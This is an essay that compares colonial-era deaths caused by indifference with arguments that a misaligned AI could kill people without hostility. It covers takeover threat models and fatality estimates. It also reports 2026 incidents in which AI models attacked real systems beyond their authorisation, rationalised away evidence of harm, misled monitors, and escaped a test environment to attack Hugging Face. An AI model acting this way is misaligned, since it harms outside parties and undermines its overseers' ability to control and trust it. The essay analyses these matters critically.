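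Most historians explain the expulsions by fear of infection and disregard for the people in the camps, which is still a serious charge. Robert Boyd, who wrote the standard history of disease on this coast, thinks the epidemic among Indigenous people could have been avoided and that white people knew it. Governor James Douglas had inoculated Indigenous people and quarantined ships when the Hudson's Bay Company ran the colony, according to Kumtuks' *1862 Smallpox Epidemic*. At Alert Bay, further up the coast, Indigenous leaders set up a quarantine on a nearby island for people fleeing Victoria and spared their community the worst of the epidemic.

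The officials who cleared the camps wanted the people in them gone and knew that some were infected. They were at least reckless about the deaths that followed, and those who understood how smallpox spreads must have been nearly certain that it would reach the villages. A test for indifference needs a comparison with how they treated white residents, and in the same town and the same months they offered white residents vaccine while sending the people in the camps away.

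### The answer Churchill could have given

Churchill told the story of the stored vaccine partly to answer Steven Katz, the Holocaust historian, who had cited the federal vaccination policy as evidence that the government tried to protect Native people. Churchill replied that in post after post the vaccine had "languished in storerooms". Brown found no source for there being any vaccine at the trading posts on the Upper Missouri in 1837.

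Churchill could have given a much better reply. The vaccinators never reached the Mandan. Cass had specified in writing how far they should go, and Herring refused to send them back. Two historians had printed part of Cass's order in a 1945 book that Churchill cited.

Because Churchill accused the army of something it had not done, the argument turned to his footnotes. The longest section of the university committee's 124-page report dealt with this one charge, but its task was to judge Churchill's scholarship, not the conduct of Cass or Pratte. Someone who heard only the accusation and its refutation could easily have concluded that nobody was to blame for what happened to the Mandan.

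Similarly, if Swanky's theory about speculators fails, people may go back to seeing the 1862 epidemic as a natural disaster. But the case against the officials in Victoria doesn't depend on who brought smallpox into the harbour, because they drove sick people out of the camps in full view of the town.

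## The argument that an indifferent AI would be as deadly as a hostile one

The officials who cleared the camps at Victoria did not have to hate anyone to send smallpox up the coast. Some artificial intelligence researchers worry that a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not want it to have, could also kill people without hating them, and on a far larger scale.

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help with nearly everything else. The same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". Researchers at MIRI took up Omohundro's point in the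 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), adding that there was no reason to expect a machine to have a human lust for power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that great intelligence would not correct a bad goal. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he calls intelligence and motivation "in a sense orthogonal", meaning a system could pursue any goal brilliantly, however pointless. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

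We can set out the argument like this:

1. Someone builds an AI system far more capable than people, and it steers the world towards long-term goals.
2. Those goals give human life no weight.
3. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more resources, more security and less interference.
4. People can interfere, their bodies and surroundings contain useful material, and they depend on an environment that very large-scale industry would ruin.
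5. People cannot stop the system.
6. Therefore it kills everyone, or nearly everyone.

None of the premises involves hostility, and "goal" doesn't imply a feeling either. An AI has a goal in this sense if it keeps steering towards a particular result whatever gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish, for example, contests every pawn without anything like anger.

Premise 2 is the most disputed. Developers adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and they have no reliable way to check what produced the behaviour. MIRI's *The Problem* compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who ate well and so gave humans a taste for sugar. That taste was a good guide to food until people began making sweets. The comparison gives good reason to expect that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones, but weaker reason to expect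 that the AI will place no value at all on human life.

### Obstacles, raw material and side effects

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares describes three ways an indifferent AI could cause human deaths. It might kill people because they could build a second superintelligence to compete with it. It might use living things for energy. Or it might build collectors around the Sun, which would cause everything on Earth to freeze.

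| Route | What the deaths contribute to the plan | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| People are obstacles | They end the interference | Purpose |
| People are raw material | Nothing in themselves, but taking bodies apart is the plan | Purpose or knowledge, depending on the problem of closeness |
| People die from side effects | Nothing | Knowledge, or recklessness if the system sees only a risk |

The three routes differ in what would happen if everyone unexpectedly survived. If an AI tried to kill people to stop them from switching it off and they survived, they could still switch it off. Their deaths would therefore be a means to its goal, and it would be killing them on purpose, though it need not hate them. According to MIRI, people who get in the way of such a system are obstacles "in the same way that a wall counts as an obstacle".

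If the system wanted only people's atoms, it could offer the same excuse as the explorers in the flooding cave and say it would have been content for people to live on in pieces. Few would accept that excuse. In Quinn's terms, the system would be using people opportunistically, whereas removing people who are in the way is eliminative.

An AI that froze the Earth by blocking the Sun with solar collectors would be in Official B's position. It would gain nothing from the deaths, but a system able to build the collectors would almost certainly foresee the deaths. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Soares's post, thinks ordinary industry is a more plausible danger, because an AI that built factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate long before it reached the Sun.

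An "indifferent" AI could therefore do more than foresee deaths. It could kill on purpose by the first route and knowingly by the third, with the same lack of concern throughout. A hostile AI would differ mainly in that it would also hunt down people who were harmless, useless and out of the way, which an indifferent one would have no reason to do.

### What it would cost to spare people

A common reply is that space is very large, so an AI could take the asteroids and the other planets and give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone.

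The sacrifice is indeed small, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, which is about 150 million kilometres, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's radius, r, is about 6,400 kilometres, so it blocks a disc of area πr². The disc's share of the sphere is r²/4d², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would not give up resources just because the amount is small. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars. Arnault will not send a stranger 77 dollars just because he can afford to. He might spend it on something he wanted, but he would do so mainly because he wanted it, not because he is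 rich.

This is right if the system gives human survival no weight at all, because it would then give up nothing to spare people, however large the Solar System is. But even a small weight could change the conclusion. Suppose the system values human survival at a fraction *w* of everything it could ever control, and sparing people would mean giving up a fraction *c*. It will spare them if *w* is greater than *c*. The table compares a weight of one billionth with several possible values of *c*.

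| Cost of sparing people | Fraction lost (*c*) | Is a weight of one billionth enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth its sunlight, if the Sun is all the system will ever have | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes, about twice over |
| Starting a month late on five billion years of harvesting the Sun | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes, 60 times over |
| Supplying eight billion human bodies with 100 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Yes, hundreds of thousands of times over |
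| Accepting a one-in-a-million risk that the survivors take everything back | 10⁻⁶ | No, it is a thousand times too small |
| Waiting a month, if the system values each month 1 percent less than the last | 10⁻² | No, it is ten million times too small |
| Losing a tenth of everything to a rival AI that does not wait | 10⁻¹ | No, it is a hundred million times too small |

The first three rows describe a system that has already won and is under no time pressure. Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts per person comes to 800 gigawatts for all of humanity. That covers only the energy people's bodies use. Growing their food would take much more, but the total would still be tiny.

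The last three rows describe a system that is impatient or still has something to fear. If people have even a small chance of stopping it, they are a danger to it as well as a drain on its resources, and slight concern for them will not save them. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch any attempt to build a rival. Christiano thinks this is true only of a weak AI. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. If he is right, the fourth row applies during the struggle for control, and the first three apply afterwards to any survivors.

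### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Because the gain is so small, he argues, the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about people even slightly, for good or ill, which Soares's post does not settle.

Christiano gives two reasons to think an AI might spend a trillionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. First, people spend more than that share of their own resources on many things they care little about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and we spend far more than that on preserving the environment. Second, he expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like ours, because training is messy. It would be surprising if none of its many scattered preferences favoured the civilisation that built it. He still thinks an AI takeover would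 have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people.

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that is utterly indifferent, so Christiano was disputing a different claim. This is a fair defence of the post, but it doesn't support premise 2, which Soares knows the larger argument needs. He thinks making a very capable AI care about people even a little, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

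He and Yudkowsky defend this in the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They think there are many ways to care slightly about people and that few of them would do us any good. An AI might grant every human wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. Or it might like people but prefer an edited version of them, much as human conservationists would probably edit nature if they could, for instance by removing the parasites that eat animals alive. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, calls our wish to preserve nature a "weird contingent drive" that an AI need not share.

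This is a strong objection to anyone who expects slight concern to produce a good future, but it is weaker as an argument that everyone will die. People are still alive in several of the horrible futures that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. In one, an AI builds a small habitable world and satisfies people's cruel wishes along with their kind ones. Soares can still say that an AI that replaces us with a facsimile it prefers has killed us, and most people would agree. But an AI that keeps the original people in a shelter has not killed them, however badly it treats them.

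Yudkowsky and Soares regard human kindness as a product of our peculiar history, and see no reason a machine's development would repeat it. Christiano replies that many people are kind to the weak even though they evolved without anyone aiming for that result, whereas developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well. One species is very little evidence about minds in general, but it is some evidence against the view that concern for the weak almost never arises, which must be true for premise 2 to be nearly certain.

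### Trade

Another hope is that people would have something to offer an AI. *We don't trade with ants*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes part of this case. Ants could clean our pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, and we would gladly give them sugar in return. We can't arrange this because we can't talk to them, but an AI could talk to us.

Economists have a more general reason to expect trade between unequal parties, David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania does. On its own, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps some of them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they need 25 and 45 hours, so both gain even though Sylvania is slower at making both.

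But the law assumes that both countries will continue to exist and that neither can seize what the other has. It doesn't establish whether Sylvania's workers produce more than Freedonia could get from their land after removing them. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay. Soares adds that an AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

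Trade therefore protects only people who are already hard to rob. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person who can make a hundred cat videos a day. The AI could use that person's resources so much better that it would try to seize them even with only a one in fifty thousand chance of success.

This objection is weaker if AI systems gain power gradually. A system that might lose a fight has a reason to bargain, and people could use that time to make laws and agreements that the system would be worse off breaking. People would have to do this while they could still enforce them.

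Some writers also hope that an AI might keep some humans alive if it expects to meet aliens who would pay for them. Soares grants that an AI might store and sell people's brain states, though he doesn't think this is what people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to combine these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing which guesses matter.

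His overall answer is that about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance that everyone does. He reaches it by considering three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | A further 10 percent chance that it kills a large share of people |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4 percent | A further 4 percent chance of many deaths |
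| The takeover itself, if industry has not killed everyone | 5 percent | About a quarter of people on average |

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industry would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive. But he thinks such a motive is about 85 percent likely, either because the AIs care slightly or because someone else would reward them for it. He allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive is not enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other or never act on it. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and saves people from the effects of industry.

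One reader who accepted the structure of this argument put the chance of even slight care at only 10 to 15 percent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with that estimate lowers the 70 percent to about 10. Greenblatt and MIRI therefore disagree mostly over a guess about motives that nobody knows how to test.

However, Greenblatt's figures partly support the claim he is criticising. He rejects the view that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but he estimates that industrial expansion is nearly four times as likely to cause extinction as an AI's wish to harm people. An AI may also kill people during a takeover without hating them, in order to win or to stay in power. On these numbers, most of the danger comes from AIs that are not malicious.

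### What current systems have done

No existing AI system can wreck the climate or enclose the Sun, but researchers can study how AI models treat bystanders who get in the way of a task.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security tests in which the models were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. The models were also running without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released versions.

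Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September its researchers no longer took those statements at face value. They found that the models had shown what they called biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, by pursuing their task even when this could do harm.

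The worst case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted it from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model was much like Clifford's shipowner, who talked himself into believing his ship was safe.

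Of the other models, one knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Another stopped as soon as it concluded that it was on the real internet, but it carried on in most of the re-runs.

Anthropic found no sign of malice. The models had no goals beyond the task, did not work together and did not try to hide what they were doing. They also did not show complete indifference, since a system that gave outsiders no weight would not have stopped when it learned that they were real. A trained rule, rather than any concern for outsiders, may have caused the stopping, and the incidents do not show which. Recklessness is the closest legal term, but it depends on what someone believed, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold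 a belief.

These events were also rare. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a separate set of tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

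In a simulated copy of one kind of test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models. The later models may have better training, or they may be better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. In Anthropic's copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the later models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

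The incidents support one part of the argument from indifference by showing that a system can harm outsiders without wishing to, while pursuing an ordinary task that people gave it. They also show that its reasoning can mislead the people watching. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't.

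They are much weaker evidence for premise 2. Nobody's life was at stake, and no model tried to gain resources or security for a long-term goal of its own. A training choice also seems partly to blame. Anthropic had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and a version of the model trained on more of them showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably fix these faults, but that making extremely powerful models reliably safe is still an unsolved problem.

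The incidents also cannot settle the dispute between Christiano and Soares. In the worst of them, the exercise had no solution within its intended limits, so the model could leave outsiders alone only by failing the task. A system with slight concern for people and a system with none would probably have done the same thing. To tell them apart, researchers would need a case in which the model could spare people with almost no loss to its goal and does not suspect that anyone is testing it.

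## What colonial history does and does not show about indifferent AI

Writers on AI often compare its dangers to colonisation, and most of them do so to make a point about power. Few use the history to argue that an indifferent power can kill as many people as a hostile one.

### Who makes the comparison

The physicist Stephen Hawking suggested in a 2010 documentary that advanced aliens might be nomads looking for planets to conquer, and in 2016 he compared meeting them to Native Americans encountering Columbus (National Geographic, 2018). He also imagined them raiding the Earth for resources because they had used up their own (Centauri Dreams, *The Enigma of Contact*, 2010). Hawking's aliens are greedy and stronger than us, and they would attack us on purpose, though not necessarily out of hatred.

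Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wanted to know how large an advantage an AI would need to seize power. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) describes how two Spaniards and a Portuguese commander conquered large regions within a few years. He warns that he is not a historian, and that by "successful" he means only that the men achieved their goals. In a later discussion, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that Spanish armour was similar to what the Aztecs had, only better, and that an AI might likewise win wars through modest improvements to weapons. This argument is also about power, and the men it describes were certainly not indifferent to conquest.

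In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the Aztecs, who had never seen a gun, could not have guessed what one would do, and that we may be no better at guessing how a superintelligence would defeat us. They argue separately that it would be indifferent to us.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* with what he calls the "second species" argument. In this argument, advanced AIs would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. It doesn't depend on what the AIs want, though Carlsmith admits that the logic is far from airtight. He also asks how agents with different values should treat one another, and he notes in a later essay that, on Yudkowsky's account, humans want extreme control over the future too. If AIs turn out to have interests that matter morally, humans could be the colonisers.

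### What the cases support

Colonial history supports the claim that a powerful group can cause an enormous number of deaths without wanting anyone to die, though these writers mostly leave this claim aside. The mine owners of Hispaniola wanted gold, and Leopold wanted rubber. So having no reason to hate us would not be enough to make an AI safe.

The cases do not show how often this happens, since historians study Hispaniola partly because so many people died there. Claire Zabel's forum post *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* compares Australia with New Zealand, which the British settled about fifty years later. The Māori were more valuable to the British as trading partners, and in several battles a small number of Māori held off a larger British force. By then the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had also become something of a scandal. The Māori population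 still fell, from perhaps 100,000 in 1769 to about 42,000 in 1896, but the Māori kept far more bargaining power than most Aboriginal peoples did. Trade, resistance and criticism all helped the Māori at the same time, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

The colonial cases also do not show that everyone would die under an indifferent AI. By the figures Koch and colleagues used, about a tenth of the population of the Americas remained in 1600. But some people survived because colonists were too few and too slow to reach them, and a far more capable AI would not have that limitation.

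### Labour, sympathy and critics

Colonisers often needed the labour of the people they ruled, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive. An AI with enough robots would lack that reason. But the demand for labour also killed people, because colonists who could replace their labourers worked them to death. An AI that did not need human labour would have no reason to force people into mines. It would be more like the settlers Wolfe describes, who wanted the land and had little use for its owners. On balance, not needing people makes an AI more dangerous, but only once it can do without the people who run power stations and make computer chips.

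Colonisers were also capable of pity for their victims. Montesinos preached against the mine owners, and Scott stopped the summer journeys. An AI might have nothing like pity, and it could easily do worse than people who were capable of pity and still let so many die. But colonisers also felt hatred, fear and a wish for revenge, which led to much of the deliberate killing. An AI without emotions would have no reason to write letters like Amherst's. Still, most colonial deaths did not come from hatred, so a lack of pity seems likely to do more harm than a lack of hatred would prevent.

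Sympathy did the most good when it moved people who had power over the colonisers. Leopold gave up the Congo because of public pressure. An AI that had already taken control would have no public to answer to, which would make it more dangerous than Leopold.

For now, people have much more power over AI than colonised peoples had over their colonisers. Developers choose whether to build an AI system, and they can test it, retrain it or switch it off, whereas the Taíno had no such control over Columbus's expeditions. This is the most hopeful difference between the two cases, and it is also why developers' conduct matters so much.

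### Disease and foresight

Disease weakens the comparison more than anything else. It caused most of the deaths in the Americas, and the colonists who carried it did not understand it. An AI would not carry disease, so the 90 percent fall in population is not a sound estimate of what an AI would do.

Disease also complicates Kokotajlo's examples, as he partly recognises by including smallpox in his account. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed its ruler, Cuitláhuac, before Cortés began his siege the next year. Cortés's victory is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what a small advantage can do by itself. An AI that wanted the same help from an epidemic would have to start one, and it would then be killing on purpose, as a means to its goal.

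A system that predicts better than people would foresee more of its side effects, so fewer of the deaths it caused would be accidents. It would seldom be like Official E, who could not have known about the fever, and more often like Official B, who was certain that people would die.

Whether better prediction makes an AI system safer depends on how much weight the system gives to lives. Suppose an official thinks that removing people from their land has a 2 percent chance of starting an epidemic that would kill 4,000 of them, and he counts each death as a loss of £10. His expected loss is £800, so he goes ahead if the land is worth £5,000. If he knew the epidemic was certain, he would expect a loss of £40,000 and leave the people where they were. An official who gives their deaths no weight would go ahead in both cases.

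An AI with even slight concern for people might therefore avoid some of the colonisers' mistakes, such as the Jeronymites' decision to gather people into villages just before smallpox arrived. Without that concern, it would knowingly cause the kind of harm that some colonisers caused by accident. Good foresight isn't guaranteed either, since the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents explained away evidence that their targets were real.

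### Culpable, or only dangerous?

A flood has no concern for the people it drowns, but nobody thinks it is culpable. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that today's AI agents lack human-like intentions. If liability depends on intention, people might escape it by leaving the harmful act to an AI. They would therefore hold the people who design, deploy and use AI systems responsible under objective standards, such as reasonable care. On their view, a current AI system can be dangerous, but any culpable indifference belongs to people.

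The philosopher Christian List takes a different view in his 2021 article "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence". He points out that we already live with powerful agents that are not human, such as corporations, and tentatively argues that an AI system could be a morally responsible agent under similar conditions. In his work with Philip Pettit, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

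1. It faces a choice that matters morally.
2. It can understand the reasons for and against each option and judge between them.
3. It has enough control to act on its judgement.

A flood cannot know or weigh reasons, but an AI trained on human writing could know the reasons against killing as well as anyone. It might still be incapable of giving them any weight. It would then resemble a person born without the capacity for moral concern, and philosophers disagree about whether such a person is blameworthy or just dangerous. If the AI could have given weight to human lives and did not, List's view would allow us to call it culpably indifferent in much the same sense as a government.

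The evidence from current models is thin, since a trained rule may be all that made some of the models in Anthropic's incidents stop.

Courts may not have to settle the philosophical question. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed new strategies.

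The scholar Shruti Rajagopalan also thinks legal personhood is the wrong solution, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without an identifiable human in that role.

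Whether an AI is culpable affects whom we blame, but not how many people it might kill. Blaming the AI would not excuse the people who built it, just as blaming a ministry does not excuse its members.

### Developers who go on after a warning

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

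The nonprofits support their case with the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He may have been half joking, but he also wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

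Nobody in the case accuses the companies of trying to kill people, so purpose is not in question. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports the allegation that they "knowingly" created technology that poses catastrophic risks. But knowing of a risk of death is different from knowing that people will die. Even if Amodei had meant a 25 percent chance that everyone dies, which he did not say, he would be far from practically certain of it, so the charge that fits the evidence is recklessness.

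The leaders' statements are strong evidence that they were aware of the risk, so the dispute is mainly about whether taking it is justified. A surgeon may take a 25 percent risk with a dying patient, but the patient has usually agreed to the operation, whereas most people have not agreed to the development of advanced AI. The benefits would also have to be very large, because even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the estimated 54.5 million lost in the Americas by 1600.

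An important difference between developers and colonial officials is that developers and their families would be in danger too, as if Official C had moved to the fever valley with everyone else. This makes it harder to accuse developers of caring less about other people's lives than about their own, but people can be reckless even when they share the danger, as a driver can be with his own children in the car. Developers also expect to make a great deal of money, which most of the people they put at risk will not share.

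A second lawsuit concerns harm that has already happened. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's staff were reckless if they ignored signs of danger, and negligent if they missed signs that reasonable staff would have noticed.

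According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Like Official E after his soldiers report the first deaths, a company in that position may not have foreseen the first loss of control, but it cannot say it did not foresee the later ones. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the exact way an AI caused harm was new or hard to understand. The judges in the Queensland cleaver case reasoned similarly when they asked whether serious injury was foreseeable.

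### What the developers answer

The five companies did not immediately respond in public to the nonprofits' suit, and Meta declined to comment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI has responded to similar cases. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman says that Bonta has singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that since the attack the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

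These precautions are evidence against indifference, since Simons treats an effort to prevent harm as a sign of proper concern. But they do not show that the remaining risk is justified. Scott's decision to suspend the summer journeys also counted in his favour, but he still kept the Cherokee in the camps. A laboratory makes a poor defence by pointing out that others have the same problem, though this is a good reason to regulate all of them.

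Anthropic has long justified developing powerful AI by arguing that if the technology is coming anyway, the world is better off with developers who take safety seriously at the frontier than with only those who don't. If Anthropic is right about the facts, its decision to continue could reduce the total risk, in which case it would not be reckless.

But each company can make this argument by pointing to the others. An order binding all five would largely remove the excuse about American rivals. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of falling behind China. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore support enforceable limits on everyone, including itself. If it opposes them, it helps create the race it cites as an excuse.
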